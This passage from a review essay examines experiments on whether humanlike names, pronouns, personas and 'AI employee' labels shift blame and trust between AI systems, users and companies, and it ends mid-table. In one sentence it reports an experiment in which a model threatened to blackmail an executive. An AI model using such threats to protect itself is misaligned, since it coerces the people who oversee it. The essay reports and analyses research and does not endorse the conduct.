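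Even if anthropomorphism raises the blame on the AI system, and people who blame the system more blame the company less, it doesn't follow that anthropomorphism lowers the blame on the company. Suppose the correlation between anthropomorphic wording and blame on the AI system were 0.3. Given the −0.68 correlation between blame on the system and blame on the company, the correlation between the wording and blame on the company could still be anything from −0.90 to +0.50, so the wording might even increase the company's blame.

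A simpler comparison would test displacement directly by checking whether people who read about the humanlike assistant gave the company lower ratings than people who read about the plain one. In their abstract, Mello and colleagues report such a comparison for the AI system but not for the company.

The abstract also leaves open whether participants used a separate scale for each party or divided a fixed total. When *k* parties share a fixed total and their shares vary equally, the average correlation between any two shares is −1/(*k* − 1), which is −1 for two parties and −0.5 for three. A correlation of −0.68 could then be largely a result of the fixed total. If participants used separate scales, the same figure would suggest that people think more responsibility for the machine means less for the company, but it wouldn't show that the wording made them think so.

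### An experiment that favours no effect

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a different kind of exposure by having four groups read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. The articles were about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which choose what to show people on sites such as Netflix). Between January and May 2026, they recruited 900 people in the United States with no background in computer science, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test.

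Hou and colleagues edited the articles into two versions, changing verbs associated with humans and whether AI was the doer of an action or the means. In the personifying version, for example, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version has "the mechanisms behind them". They kept the facts the same as far as possible, and the articles were neither for nor against AI.

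Before and after reading, participants judged six short scenarios in which somebody used an AI system and something went wrong. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about allergies, and the customer had a life-threatening reaction. Participants ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system from most to least responsible, with no ties. Hou and colleagues averaged each party's rank and compared how much that average changed in the personifying and plain groups.

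They analysed the results with Bayes factors, which can provide evidence for the absence of an effect. An ordinary significance test can only fail to find one. A Bayes factor of 6 in favour of no effect means that the data are six times as probable if the wording does nothing as they are if it has an effect of roughly the size the researchers specified. By convention, a value above 3 is moderate evidence and a value above 10 is strong. These were the values in favour of no effect:

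| Whose responsibility | Both technologies | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 6.67 | 2.64 | 1.55 |
| Developer or deployer | 6.36 | 4.91 | 3.63 |
| AI system | 7.32 | 2.82 | 4.33 |

The study also covered opinions on other topics, such as whether AI will replace doctors and whether humans could lose control of it. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The personifying articles about language models also did not make readers more likely to personify a chatbot when describing one in their own words.

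The strength of this evidence on responsibility depends on the effect size the researchers expected. They specified a typical effect of a quarter of a place in a party's average rank, which is quite large, since no group's average moved by much more than a tenth of a place during the study. When they repeated the analysis with expected effects half as large, none of the six responsibility results for the separate technologies reached 3, and one very slightly favoured an effect. The data are therefore evidence against a large shift in responsibility, but they can hardly distinguish a small shift from none.

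Two other limits of the experiment matter more for the question of blame. The first is that the personifying language appeared in articles participants had read earlier, not in the description of the harm. Everyone read the same account of the restaurant's chatbot. This is like reading for half an hour about AI systems that think and decide, then judging Larkfield from a plain report of the overdose. Hou and colleagues tested whether the effect of personifying language carries over from general reading to a new case, not whether "Mia told a customer" changes how people judge Mia's mistake.

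The other limit concerns a fifth group of 97 people, included to show that one reading session could change people's answers. This group read alarming articles about AI, including one on an experiment in which a model threatened to blackmail an executive. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society much more negatively (Bayes factor above 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37).

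The responsibility rankings did not change in the same way. The evidence favoured no change for the user (4.83) and for the developer or deployer (3.27), and it was inconclusive for the AI system. So the alarming articles showed that some of the survey's questions could detect a change, but they did not show this for the questions about responsibility. Perhaps the articles gave people no reason to rank the parties differently. Rankings also can't detect a change in blame that leaves the parties in the same order.

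The alarming articles are also an imperfect check because participants saw different scenarios before and after reading. Hou and colleagues assessed these articles only by comparing the same people before and after, so a difference between the two sets of scenarios could have hidden a real change or created a false one. Their comparison of the personifying and plain groups does not have this problem, because both groups saw the same scenarios in the same order.

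### Trust and perceived minds

Two other experiments on descriptions found no overall effect, but neither tested blame. Inie and colleagues asked participants which of two similar products they would trust for their own use, one with a personifying description and one with a plain description. Participants picked the product with the personifying description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51 per cent.

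Preferences varied by product, which the overall figure doesn't show. People preferred the personifying pitches for recommendation systems and personal assistants, but the plain one for a legal product called Judy. The kind of product seemed to matter more than the wording. Because each participant had to choose between two different products, some choices had little to do with wording. One person trusted software to transport goods more than to transport people, and others said they were choosing the lesser of two evils.

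Dorsch and Deroy (2025) compared the effects of labelling AI in cars "trustworthy" and "reliable". Hou and colleagues cite this work, and work by Inie and colleagues, as finding no overall effect on judgments of AI products. The comparison is a weak test of describing AI as an agent, because "trustworthy" is a word people use for each other but doesn't describe the car as doing anything.

Inie and colleagues also found a drawback of plain language, which is that some participants did not realise the descriptions were about AI. One trusted an assistant called Cameron with personal data "more than any AI", although the "automatic pattern matching" in its pitch meant AI. If a news report used similar wording after an accident, readers might blame the company more because they did not know an AI system was involved, which would be a poor reason even if the company deserved the blame.

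Stronger messages do affect how people think about AI systems. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

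People who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups (2.76 compared with 2.40 on a seven-point scale). The difference was about half a point for thinking and emotions, and close to zero for bodily states such as tiredness. The overall difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the capacities mentioned in the video. They found the same pattern with 604 new participants nine months later.

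However, people who watched the companion video trusted the output of language models less than people who watched the video about tools (4.31 compared with 4.77). In the first study by Mello and colleagues, by contrast, 309 people chatted with a language model and trusted it more when it used more anthropomorphic language. The results may differ because talking to a friendly chatbot builds trust, whereas hearing that it resembles a friend makes people wonder whether it gets things wrong as friends do.

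People can therefore see more of a mind in an AI system without trusting it more, so the lack of an effect on trust is weak evidence about blame. The companion video shows that a message can make AI systems seem to have more of a mind, which is one step in the argument that blame moves away from the maker. But each video had a section with its own content, so the videos differed in their claims as well as their wording, and no participant was asked to judge a case of harm.

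### Which differences could explain the results

The studies' conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. The most important difference is probably where participants encountered the language describing AI as an agent. Petersen and Almor, and Mello and colleagues, varied the description of the system that participants were judging, while Hou and colleagues varied what participants had read about AI beforehand. People may pick up an impression from an article and still judge a new case on its facts. If so, the wording of an accident report could affect blame even though the wording of an earlier magazine article does not. Hou and colleagues also accept that years of repeated exposure might have an effect that a single session did not.

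Readers' experience with AI may also matter. Petersen and Almor submitted their article in September 2024, and most of their students had hardly used AI. In the sample that Hou and colleagues recruited in 2026, 89 per cent had used a chatbot and 74 per cent interacted with AI systems at least occasionally. If the wording mainly affects people who don't already have their own idea of AI, it should have had less effect in 2026 on how much they blamed the AI system, and this effect may continue to fade as chatbots become more familiar. The effect on blame for the company might not fade in the same way, because it was Petersen and Almor's more experienced students who seem to have blamed the company less in the agentive version.

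The parties also had different roles. In the Dr. A.I. story, the company was the main target of blame. In the scenarios used by Hou and colleagues, it was often a user who copied a wrong answer or sent a report without checking it, so participants on average ranked the user as most responsible, the company second and the AI system least. The company may therefore have had less blame to shift away, and a change in wording might instead shift blame between the user and the AI system. Hou and colleagues also combined the developer and deployer into one party, so their results can't show whether blame passes from one company to the other.

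These experiments provide better evidence that agentive or humanlike descriptions increase blame on an AI system than that they reduce blame on its maker. In Joo's study of Tay, for example, the persona increased blame on the system but did not reduce blame on the company. The only evidence that such descriptions reduce blame on the company is Petersen and Almor's puzzling model and a correlation that could have arisen without any effect of wording.

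Researchers could test this better by describing one harmful act in two ways, keeping the facts about the company the same, and asking readers to rate the developer, deployer, user and AI system on separate scales. They would need a much larger sample than the Dr. A.I. study, which had a good chance of detecting only changes of about 12 points or more in the company's average rating. To detect a 3-point change reliably, they would need roughly 900 readers for each version.

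## What do names, pronouns and personas do to blame?

Researchers have mostly studied an AI system's name together with other humanlike features, such as a face or a voice, and have asked about trust more often than blame. Researchers who studied reactions to harm got results in both directions. People blamed a self-driving car and its makers less for a crash when the car had a persona, but they thought less of an investment company when the software that lost its customers' money had a name.

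### A car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) had 100 people use a driving simulator and assigned each of them at random to one of three cars:

- An ordinary car, which the participant drove.
- A self-driving car, which could control its own steering and speed. An experimenter explained these features, suggested when to use them and described what was about to happen.
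- The same self-driving car with a persona. The researchers called it Iris, presented it as female and played recordings of a human voice, which followed nearly the same script as the experimenter.

After a first drive of about six minutes, participants rated how much they trusted the car and how well it could sense, anticipate and plan. Towards the end of a second drive, another car pulled out quickly and hit them. The researchers had designed this crash to be almost unavoidable, and only one participant avoided it.

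Participants then rated how responsible the car, its designers and the company behind it were. They also imagined the same crash on a real road and rated how strongly they felt that the car should be destroyed, its engineer punished and the company punished. Waytz and colleagues averaged these six answers into one measure of blame. Their measure of trust combined the earlier ratings with signs of calm during the crash, including heart rate and how startled participants looked on video.

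| Average | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike mind, from 0 to 10 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| Trust | −0.52 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Blame for the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

The figures for trust and blame are standardised, so zero is the average for all participants. People blamed the plain self-driving car far more than the ordinary one, which does nothing by itself. The persona removed about a third of that extra blame. Waytz and colleagues had predicted this. They expected participants to trust Iris more, and reasoned that people see little reason to blame a trusted driver for a crash somebody else causes.

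The study, which General Motors helped to fund, covers only a crash that another driver plainly caused. The simulator could not give every participant the same crash with their own car at fault, so nobody knows whether Iris would have been blamed less or more after causing one. This limits how far a carmaker could use the study as an argument for personas.

The blame score combines the car with its designers and the company, so it can't show whether blame moved between them. But the six answers had a reliability of 0.90, which implies an average correlation of about 0.6, so people who blamed the car more generally blamed its makers more too. Part of that correlation probably comes from the ordinary car, which gave people little reason to blame either. Even so, it is the opposite of what Mello and colleagues found for a home assistant, where people who held the machine more responsible held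 the company less responsible.

The study also cannot isolate the effect of the name, because Iris had a gender and a voice too, and the source of the explanations changed. A person told participants what was about to happen with the plain self-driving car, while with Iris the same information seemed to come from the car. Participants may have trusted Iris because the car appeared to know what it was doing, and a nameless voice might have had the same effect.

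### From "Paul" to "I"

If personas protect machines by building trust, it matters whether a name can build trust without a voice. *How Linguistic Framing Affects Factory Workers' Initial Trust in Collaborative Robots* (Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel, 2022) provides some evidence. Factory workers read about either "Paul" or the "UR-5", both names for a collaborative robot, a type that works beside people without a barrier. The descriptions varied in how humanlike the robot sounded and whether it sounded like a partner or a rival for the workers' jobs.

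The humanlike description raised trust only among workers who saw the robot as a partner. Kopp and colleagues suggest that people react differently to the prospect of losing a job to a person than to a machine. A persona may therefore fail to build trust among people who already suspect the company's motives for using the technology.

Kopp (2022) describes a second experiment in *Vertrauen in Roboter und dessen Beeinflussbarkeit durch sprachliches Framing*, a dissertation on trust in robots. Students worked with a real robot in a laboratory, and the wording had no significant effect on how they saw it. The students knew more about robots than the factory workers did and had a real machine in front of them, and either difference could explain this result. Reading about the robot did not raise their trust, but working with it did so considerably.

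Neither experiment measured blame. If the presence of a real machine explains the difference, a persona's name might influence newspaper readers who have never used the product more than customers who have. People may also underestimate how much such language influences them. In Kopp's preliminary research, employees considered humanlike qualities irrelevant to factory robots, yet their own descriptions of the robots showed signs of humanising them.

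Studies comparing "I" with "the system" changed less wording than the robot studies did, but they measured trust instead of blame. For *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues had 2,165 US adults ask a simulated chatbot 20 set questions. Each reply began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and the rest was identical. Some participants only read the replies, while others also heard a computer-generated voice.

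Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues found that using "I" did not make the system seem more humanlike or more trustworthy overall. Participants rated its replies about medications as more accurate when it used "I", but its replies about careers as less accurate. They also thought a wrong answer would be less risky to rely on if it was about medications, and more risky if it was about careers. Perhaps "I" sounds like an expert when the subject is drugs and like someone with an opinion when the subject is careers, though the researchers call their similar explanation speculative.

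The voice had a broader effect, making the system seem more humanlike and its information more accurate. This may be because participants heard the voice throughout each reply but could easily skip an opening phrase they had already seen several times. In their 2026 comparison of four generations, Cohn and colleagues also found a consistent effect of the voice but no general effect of "I". Adults aged 18 to 26 saw the system as less humanlike and trusted it less than older people did, but the voice and the pronoun did not affect them differently.

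The medication result is the closest to the Larkfield case. A customer who sees "Here's what I found" above a painkiller dose may be slightly more likely to believe the dose is correct.

### A voice without a name

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, measured responsibility by giving 746 people a short story about a driver with an AI assistant. In some versions the assistant gave spoken instructions, and in others it made the steering wheel vibrate. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated the driver and the assistant separately, on scales from −100 to 100.

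The speaking assistant and the vibrating one received similar ratings. The estimated effect of the voice was close to zero, with a confidence interval of about 20 points in either direction on a 200-point scale. That rules out a very large effect but not a modest one. Participants read about the voice rather than hearing it, which may explain why the result differs from those for Iris and the simulated chatbot.

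Whether the assistant was active mattered much more. After a crash, an active assistant scored 47 points higher for responsibility than an inactive one, and the driver scored 28 points lower. When the driver avoided the crash, the active assistant scored 137 points higher, so being active added much more to its credit than to its blame. Longin and colleagues then gave another 194 people the crash story with an ordinary warning device in place of the AI assistant, and concluded that the device did not share responsibility with the driver in this way.

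This is evidence that people shift responsibility to a machine even when it has no persona, since the label "AI" was enough, although most participants described the assistant as a tool. They held the driver, who was using the assistant, less responsible. But they rated only the driver and the assistant, so the experiment doesn't show whether the carmaker's responsibility would have changed too.

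### Gender and the expectation of help

A gendered persona can bring in stereotypes that a name such as UR-5 does not. In *Who is responsible?*, a philosophical paper with no experiment of its own, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) examine how these stereotypes could affect blame for robots' errors. They start from P. F. Strawson's view that people hold each other responsible through feelings such as resentment, which express a demand for better treatment. They object that such feelings often enforce social roles instead of moral rules. For example, people who expect women to be patient and helpful may resent a woman for failing to help when they would not resent a man.

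Stedtler and Leventi think the same could happen with machines. People might resent an unhelpful reply more from an assistant with a female persona than from one with a male persona. They might also blame a bystander. If a robot gets stuck, people may expect a woman nearby to help it and fault her if she doesn't, but praise a man who helps. Both reactions draw attention away from the manufacturer, which Stedtler and Leventi consider the proper target of blame for many errors. They fear that people overlook the manufacturer's connection to the harm when the robot appears to be a separate being.

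The experiments they review only partly support this argument. Mahmood and Huang found that men preferred apologetic voice assistants to have female rather than male voices. Hu and colleagues found that people were more willing to use a service robot whose gender matched the stereotype for its job, but this preference reversed once the robot made errors. Bryant, Borenstein and Howard found no link between such a match and trust.

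Most of these results concern liking, trust or willingness to use a robot. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that a female "virtual nurse" could please Larkfield's customers until its first serious mistake and then put them off. They don't show whether customers would blame the chatbot or the pharmacy for it. Stedtler and Leventi call for experiments on how a robot's apparent identity affects blame.

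### An algorithm called Charles

People often judge a company less harshly when software makes a mistake than when an employee does, as Bigman and colleagues found for discrimination in hiring. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, tested whether this still holds when the software has a name. They first had 403 people read about a fictional company, HMS Investments. When an error had cost customers money, people thought better of the company if an algorithm had made the error than if a financial manager had. When there was no error, the company's use of algorithms rather than employees made no reliable difference to people's opinion of it.

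In a later experiment, 372 people read that HMS was in crisis because of such an error. The error came from a financial manager, a "financial algorithm program" or the "financial algorithm program Charles". Participants rated their attitude to the company, with higher scores meaning a more favourable view. They also had a chance to win a $5 bonus and said how much of it they would give to a food charity through HMS.

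| Source of the error | Attitude to HMS | Donation through HMS |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.25 | $2.05 |
| Algorithm called Charles | 3.74 | $1.60 |
| Financial manager | 3.63 | $1.57 |

The name removed most of the leniency. People treated HMS about as harshly for an error by Charles as for an error by a human manager. The differences between the named and unnamed algorithms were fairly small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the name had no effect, differences at least that large would each arise by chance about 3 or 4 times in 100. Still, Srinivasan and Abi registered the study in advance, and both differences were in the direction they had predicted.

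This study comes unusually close to testing a name alone, but it didn't measure blame. Someone can think badly of a company, or avoid giving money through it, without judging it to be at fault. Participants may have blamed HMS more because of the name, or they may have found it distasteful for a company in crisis to call its software Charles.

Srinivasan and Abi attribute the effect to mind perception, arguing that a named algorithm seems to have more of a mind, so people hold it more responsible and think less of the company. This is the opposite of blame displacement, because blaming the algorithm would hurt the company. The experiment with Charles didn't measure how much of a mind participants thought the algorithm had or how responsible they held it. Participants were also hardly more likely to think that the source of the error was human when the algorithm had a name (4.26 out of 7,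 compared with 4.15).

Another of their experiments, involving 251 people and a fault in Fiat Chrysler's cruise control, did measure both steps, though it compared an algorithm with employees instead of a named algorithm with an unnamed one. The results fit the explanation so far. Participants who saw more of a mind in the source of the error held it more responsible, and those who held it more responsible had a lower opinion of the company.

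But seeing more of a mind in the source was also directly linked to a better opinion of the company, and this link was stronger than the indirect one through responsibility. With both links combined, each extra point of perceived mind went with an opinion about 0.2 points higher. If that pattern applied to Charles, a name that made the algorithm seem to have more of a mind should have slightly improved attitudes to HMS. So the name's effect on those attitudes probably has another explanation.

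Another result suggests that people's expectations of the software affected their judgment. When 310 people read that Twitter had shown users offensive posts by mistake, they thought worse of the company if its software was described as an algorithm that could learn from data than if it was described only as an algorithm (4.21 compared with 4.76). The learning algorithm had no name or persona but sounded more capable, and it hurt Twitter's standing as much as human employees did.

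### Broken expectations

Marketing researchers call it an expectation violation when a product performs worse than a customer expected. Disappointment depends on the gap between what the product seemed to offer and what it delivered. Suppose a Larkfield customer expects help worth 5 out of 10 from an "automated dose checker" and 8 out of 10 from Mia, the virtual nurse. If the help is worth 3, the gap is 2 points for the dose checker and 5 for Mia, although the service is identical.

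Here, customers only have to expect more because of the name, the title and the picture. Unlike with mind perception, they don't have to believe that Mia has a mind or that a chatbot can be at fault. Since Larkfield chose the persona, a customer who feels misled has a reason to hold it against the company. A persona could therefore make the company look worse even if customers don't blame the chatbot.

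Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022), in *Blame the Bot*, propose this explanation for how angry customers react to humanlike chatbots. In one experiment, 197 people imagined that a new camera had arrived broken just before a trip. Some read only the basic facts. Others read a version meant to make them angry, in which the delivery was late and customer service put them on hold and passed them from one person to another. All then used a simulated chat, which ended with a promise that a representative would contact them.

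For half of the participants, the chat was with "the Automated Customer Service Center". For the others, it was with "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", who had a picture and used "I". Crolic and colleagues chose a name and picture that people in earlier tests had seen as neither male nor female, which makes gender an unlikely cause of the results. They also ran a separate version of the experiment with a sad scenario. Participants rated their satisfaction from one to five stars:

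| Scenario | Automated Customer Service Center | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Sad | 1.90 | 2.53 |

The Jamie persona made angry customers less satisfied and sad customers more satisfied. The small rise in satisfaction in the neutral scenario could be due to chance. The contrast between anger and sadness shows that a bad experience alone doesn't turn people against a persona. Crolic and colleagues argue that anger makes people more ready to hold others responsible and punish them, while sadness makes people less inclined to act.

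Three more experiments measured the effect on the company. Angry customers also thought less of a company with a humanlike chatbot, unless the chatbot solved their problem. They were less willing to buy from it too, and higher expectations before the chat helped explain why. In the last experiment, Crolic and colleagues lowered people's expectations of the humanlike chatbot, and the harm to the company disappeared. This supports the expectation-violation explanation more directly than the other results do, because the chatbot kept its persona and only the expectations changed.

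Some real chatbots lower expectations in this way. *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (American Marketing Association, 2021) gives the example of Slack's chatbot, which introduces itself as "just a bot" with only a few tricks. The bot still uses "I" and makes jokes, so a product can be personified without seeming especially capable.

### Evidence from real customers

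Crolic and colleagues also analysed 461,689 chatbot sessions from a mobile phone company in one European country, recorded between September 2016 and August 2017. The chatbot had a name, a cartoon picture of a young woman and a profile page that listed some of her likes and dislikes. Customers could rate each session from one to five stars, and the average rating was 2.16.

Every customer met the same persona, so there was no plain chatbot for comparison. The researchers counted how often customers typed the chatbot's name, which they took as a sign of treating it like a person. They measured anger by the proportion of angry words in each customer's messages. Typing the name was associated with lower satisfaction ratings among angry customers, but not among customers who used no angry words.

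This evidence is weaker than the size of the data set makes it look. Customers left ratings in only 7.5 per cent of sessions, though the statistical model allowed for differences between those who did and didn't. Customers typed the name about three times in every hundred sessions, so the result depends on a small minority. The combined effect of anger and using the name only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05). A second analysis, which sorted customers into angry and not angry, gave a similar result (p = 0.04).

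It is also unclear whether customers became dissatisfied before or after they used the chatbot's name. A customer who gets several useless answers may start typing the name in exasperation, in which case bad service caused both the use of the name and the low rating. Crolic and colleagues allowed for how well the software recognised customers' messages, but this doesn't capture everything that can go wrong in a chat. The experiments give better evidence that a persona causes dissatisfaction, while the phone company's records show a similar pattern among real customers.

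*Blame the Bot* measures satisfaction, opinions of the company and willingness to buy, but not blame on the chatbot or the company. Together with the results for Charles, its findings are good evidence that a persona can damage a company's standing after a failure. They are weaker evidence that a persona increases blame on the company, because that conclusion assumes that people who think worse of a company also find it more at fault. Joo's study of Tay, which did measure blame, found no reliable increase.

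### Names and pronouns on their own

None of these studies tests whether changing only a name, or only "it" to "she", affects who is blamed. Tay, Iris and Jamie each had several humanlike features. The experiment with Charles changed only the name, as Srinivasan and Abi describe it, but measured attitudes and donations rather than blame. The tests of "I" changed only a pronoun, but measured trust, accuracy and risk. More recent research may have tested this, but these experiments don't support any firm claim that calling a chatbot "she" changes who is blamed.

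Evidence from everyday speech can't establish whether names and pronouns affect blame, because people may choose them to suit an attitude they already have. *Believing Anthropomorphism* cites a study by Purington and colleagues of customer reviews of the Amazon Echo, a smart speaker. Owners who treated the device more like a friend or relative were more likely to write "she" or "Alexa" and less likely to write "it" or "Echo". If these owners also blamed Amazon less for a fault, their fondness for the device could explain both their choice of words and their leniency.

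A simple experiment could test this directly. Each participant would read one of four versions of a story in which a chatbot run by a company called Larkfield recommends a dangerous dose to a customer, and Larkfield then switches the chatbot off. The versions would differ only in whether thechatbot is introduced as "Larkfield's chatbot" or "Larkfield's chatbot, Mia", and whether the story then uses "it" or "her". Participants would rate separately how much they blame the chatbot, the customer, Larkfield and the software firm. Comparing the ratings would show the effect of the name, the effect of the pronoun, and whether the two together have a larger effect than either alone.

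### Fault, mood and the visible company

A persona helped in the car crash and hurt in the investment crisis, most likely because Iris was not at fault and Charles was. Both personas may have made the machine seem more competent. That impression counts in the car's favour when another driver causes the crash, but it makes the failure look worse when the software itself makes the mistake. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but the explanation also fits the chatbot that solved angry customers' problems, whose persona did the company no harm.

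Mood also matters, so one persona can have opposite effects on the same customer. The daughter was presumably calm when she first asked about the painkiller, and Mia's name may have reassured her. She was probably angry when she came back to report that her father was in hospital, and an apology from "Mia" might then have made things worse for Larkfield. The effect on news readers is harder to predict. A story about a poisoned man could make them angry on his behalf, but Crolic and colleagues studied people whose own purchase had gone wrong.

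A persona can make people disappointed in a company only if they know which company is behind it. Everyone in the experiment with Charles read about HMS Investments and then gave an opinion of it. Customers of the phone company knew whose chatbot they were using. In these settings, the persona represents the company, and a bad impression of one easily becomes a bad impression of the other. If a headline mentions only Mia, readers can't tell from it which company is behind the persona.

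Even a report that calls Mia "Larkfield's virtual nurse" identifies only the deployer. Larkfield's logo may appear beside every reply, but few customers would know which firm built the software. If the persona raises customers' expectations of Larkfield and the chatbot then fails, the pharmacy could lose their goodwill over a fault in the developer's product. Studies that ask about a single "company" would miss this difference between deployer and developer.

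## What happens when an AI system is called an employee?

A manager who checks an AI system's work has a chance to prevent harm, while customers and newspaper readers usually judge the system after something has gone wrong. If calling the system an employee makes the manager feel less responsible, it may also affect how carefully they check its work. Wiles and colleagues tested this in January 2026 with managers in human resources and finance.

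The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers in the United States, Canada and the European Union. Thirty-one per cent said that their leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee, and 23 per cent said that AI agents appeared on their organisation's staff or workflow charts. One logistics executive described an agent as an equal member of the team, with a job description and performance targets. These are percentages of managers, not companies. The share of companies that do this may be lower, because the practice is more common in large companies, which employ more managers.

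According to Kropp, Bedard, Wiles and colleagues, some leaders call AI systems employees because they hope a humanlike AI will feel less foreign to staff, and others want to show investors and customers that they are ambitious about AI. The label can also provoke a backlash. In 2024 the software company Lattice announced AI "employees" that it would onboard, train and manage like people. It withdrew some of their "rights" after criticism (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*).

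### The same documents, three authors

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers took part in the experiment. They had 20 minutes to check up to five documents with planted errors. Those in human resources checked job descriptions, and those in finance checked budgets. Wiles and colleagues randomly assigned each manager to one of three accounts of who had drafted them:

- An AI tool that the manager had recently started using.
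- ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organisational chart.
- Alex, a human employee who had also reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the chart.

The length of service may be a problem, because a manager might sensibly check a new tool more carefully than a colleague of six months. Some managers also missed the description. Afterwards, about a quarter of the tool group could not identify who had drafted the documents, compared with about a tenth of the ALEX-3 group.

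The main measure of accuracy, called F1, combines precision (*P*), the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors, with recall (*R*), the share of the planted errors that the manager flagged:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For example, a manager who flags 5 passages, 4 of them correctly, in documents with 10 planted errors has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 score of 0.53.

Managers could also ask for someone else to review the documents. Nearly all of them did when they risked nothing by asking, so Wiles and colleagues asked again with reward tickets at stake. This time, managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Managers also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, others in their organisation and the AI system.

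### Almost no effect, except in one subgroup

Wiles and colleagues analysed the 813 managers who passed an attention check, 713 of whom had submitted reviews that could be scored for accuracy. Across the full sample, calling the drafter an AI employee instead of an AI tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The results were different for managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts:

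| Measure | All managers, AI tool | Change with ALEX-3 | Organisations that list agents, AI tool | Change with ALEX-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Requested a review despite the stake | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability: manager | 59 | −1 | 51 | −9 |
| Accountability: AI system | 14 | +3 | 19 | +8 |

In the subgroup, accuracy fell by about 16 per cent of its starting value and requests for review rose by about 44 per cent. But these managers missed most of the errors either way, catching 37 per cent when a tool had drafted the documents and about 30 per cent when ALEX-3 had.

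The extra requests for review, which Wiles describes as "kicking it down the road" in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, were often the right decision. The managers had caught well under half of the errors on average, and the stake rewarded people in that position for asking. In the subgroup, managers were right about whether to ask about 17 percentage points more often with ALEX-3 than with the tool. They checked less well with ALEX-3, but more of those who needed a second reader asked for one. In a later version of the paper, Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe any further review or the final quality of the documents, so the second reader might have made up for the weaker checking.

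Accountability moved away from the person checking the work, whereas critics usually describe blame moving away from the company. In the full sample, the company's leadership received about 5 points out of 100 whether the drafter was presented as a tool or as ALEX-3, and respondents could not assign any to the software's developer. Nobody had been harmed, so the answers concern accountability for flawed documents rather than blame for an injury.

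### How a subgroup became "managers"

Many public accounts left out the condition about organisational charts. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) employs three of the four researchers. Its summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, presented the 18 per cent fall in errors found and the shifts of 9 and 8 points as results from a study of more than 1,200 managers. O'Donnell's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026) likewise said that "people" caught 18 per cent fewer errors. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) reported the fall in error detection only for the subgroup but presented the 44 per cent rise in requests as general. HCAMag and Krass both made clear that the wording had little effect on most managers.

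Rogelberg also reports that managers in the AI employee group were 7 per cent more concerned about being replaced and had 10 per cent less trust in how their workplace would use AI. In the March 2026 version of the paper, however, the experiment had no detectable effect on concern about job security. In the survey, managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee did report greater concern and lower trust, but this is a correlation, and those workplaces may have differed in many other ways.

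### Testing the subgroup result

Wiles and colleagues don't state how many managers in the experiment worked for organisations that list agents. If the proportion was 23 per cent, as in the survey, about 190 did, or just over 60 for each description of the drafter. The widely reported comparison between ALEX-3 and the tool would then depend mainly on about 125 people.

It also matters whether the researchers chose this subgroup before seeing the results, because anyone who tries enough subgroups will probably find an effect in one by chance. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the experiment three days before it began. The public part of the registration covers the three descriptions and outcomes such as error detection but doesn't mention organisational charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. Ragnar Heil, who blogged about the later version by Wiles and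 colleagues, writes that this was not their primary preregistered split. However, the managers answered the survey question about charts before they read about any drafter, so the experiment can't have influenced their answers.

The effects on accuracy and requests for review differed between the two kinds of organisation by more than chance would usually produce. The differences in the effects on the manager's and the AI system's accountability were significant only at the 10% level, a looser threshold that one in ten comparisons would meet by chance if there were no real difference.

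The statistical model creates a further problem with the accountability figures. Even in the tool group, managers in organisations that list agents gave the AI system more accountability, at 19 points compared with 12 elsewhere. A direct comparison of ALEX-3 with the tool would account for all 7 points of that difference, but the model accounts for only about 3.

This happened because Wiles and colleagues, to make their estimates more precise, combined the tool group with the group that read about the human Alex. Managers in the human group had no AI system to hold accountable, so the AI's share was zero wherever they worked. Including these managers makes the starting difference look smaller and the effect of ALEX-3 look larger. The manager's own share has a similar problem.

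A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that a direct comparison would put both shifts at about 5 or 6 points, instead of 9 and 8. With about 60 managers in each group, shifts of that size could be due to chance. The fall in accuracy would shrink from 0.07 to about 0.05, while the rise in requests would stay close to 20 points. The evidence is therefore strongest for the extra requests and weakest for the shift in accountability.

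### Which organisations list AI agents?

Organisations that list agents differ from the rest in several ways:

| Managers who reported that | Agents listed | Agents not listed |
|---|---|---|
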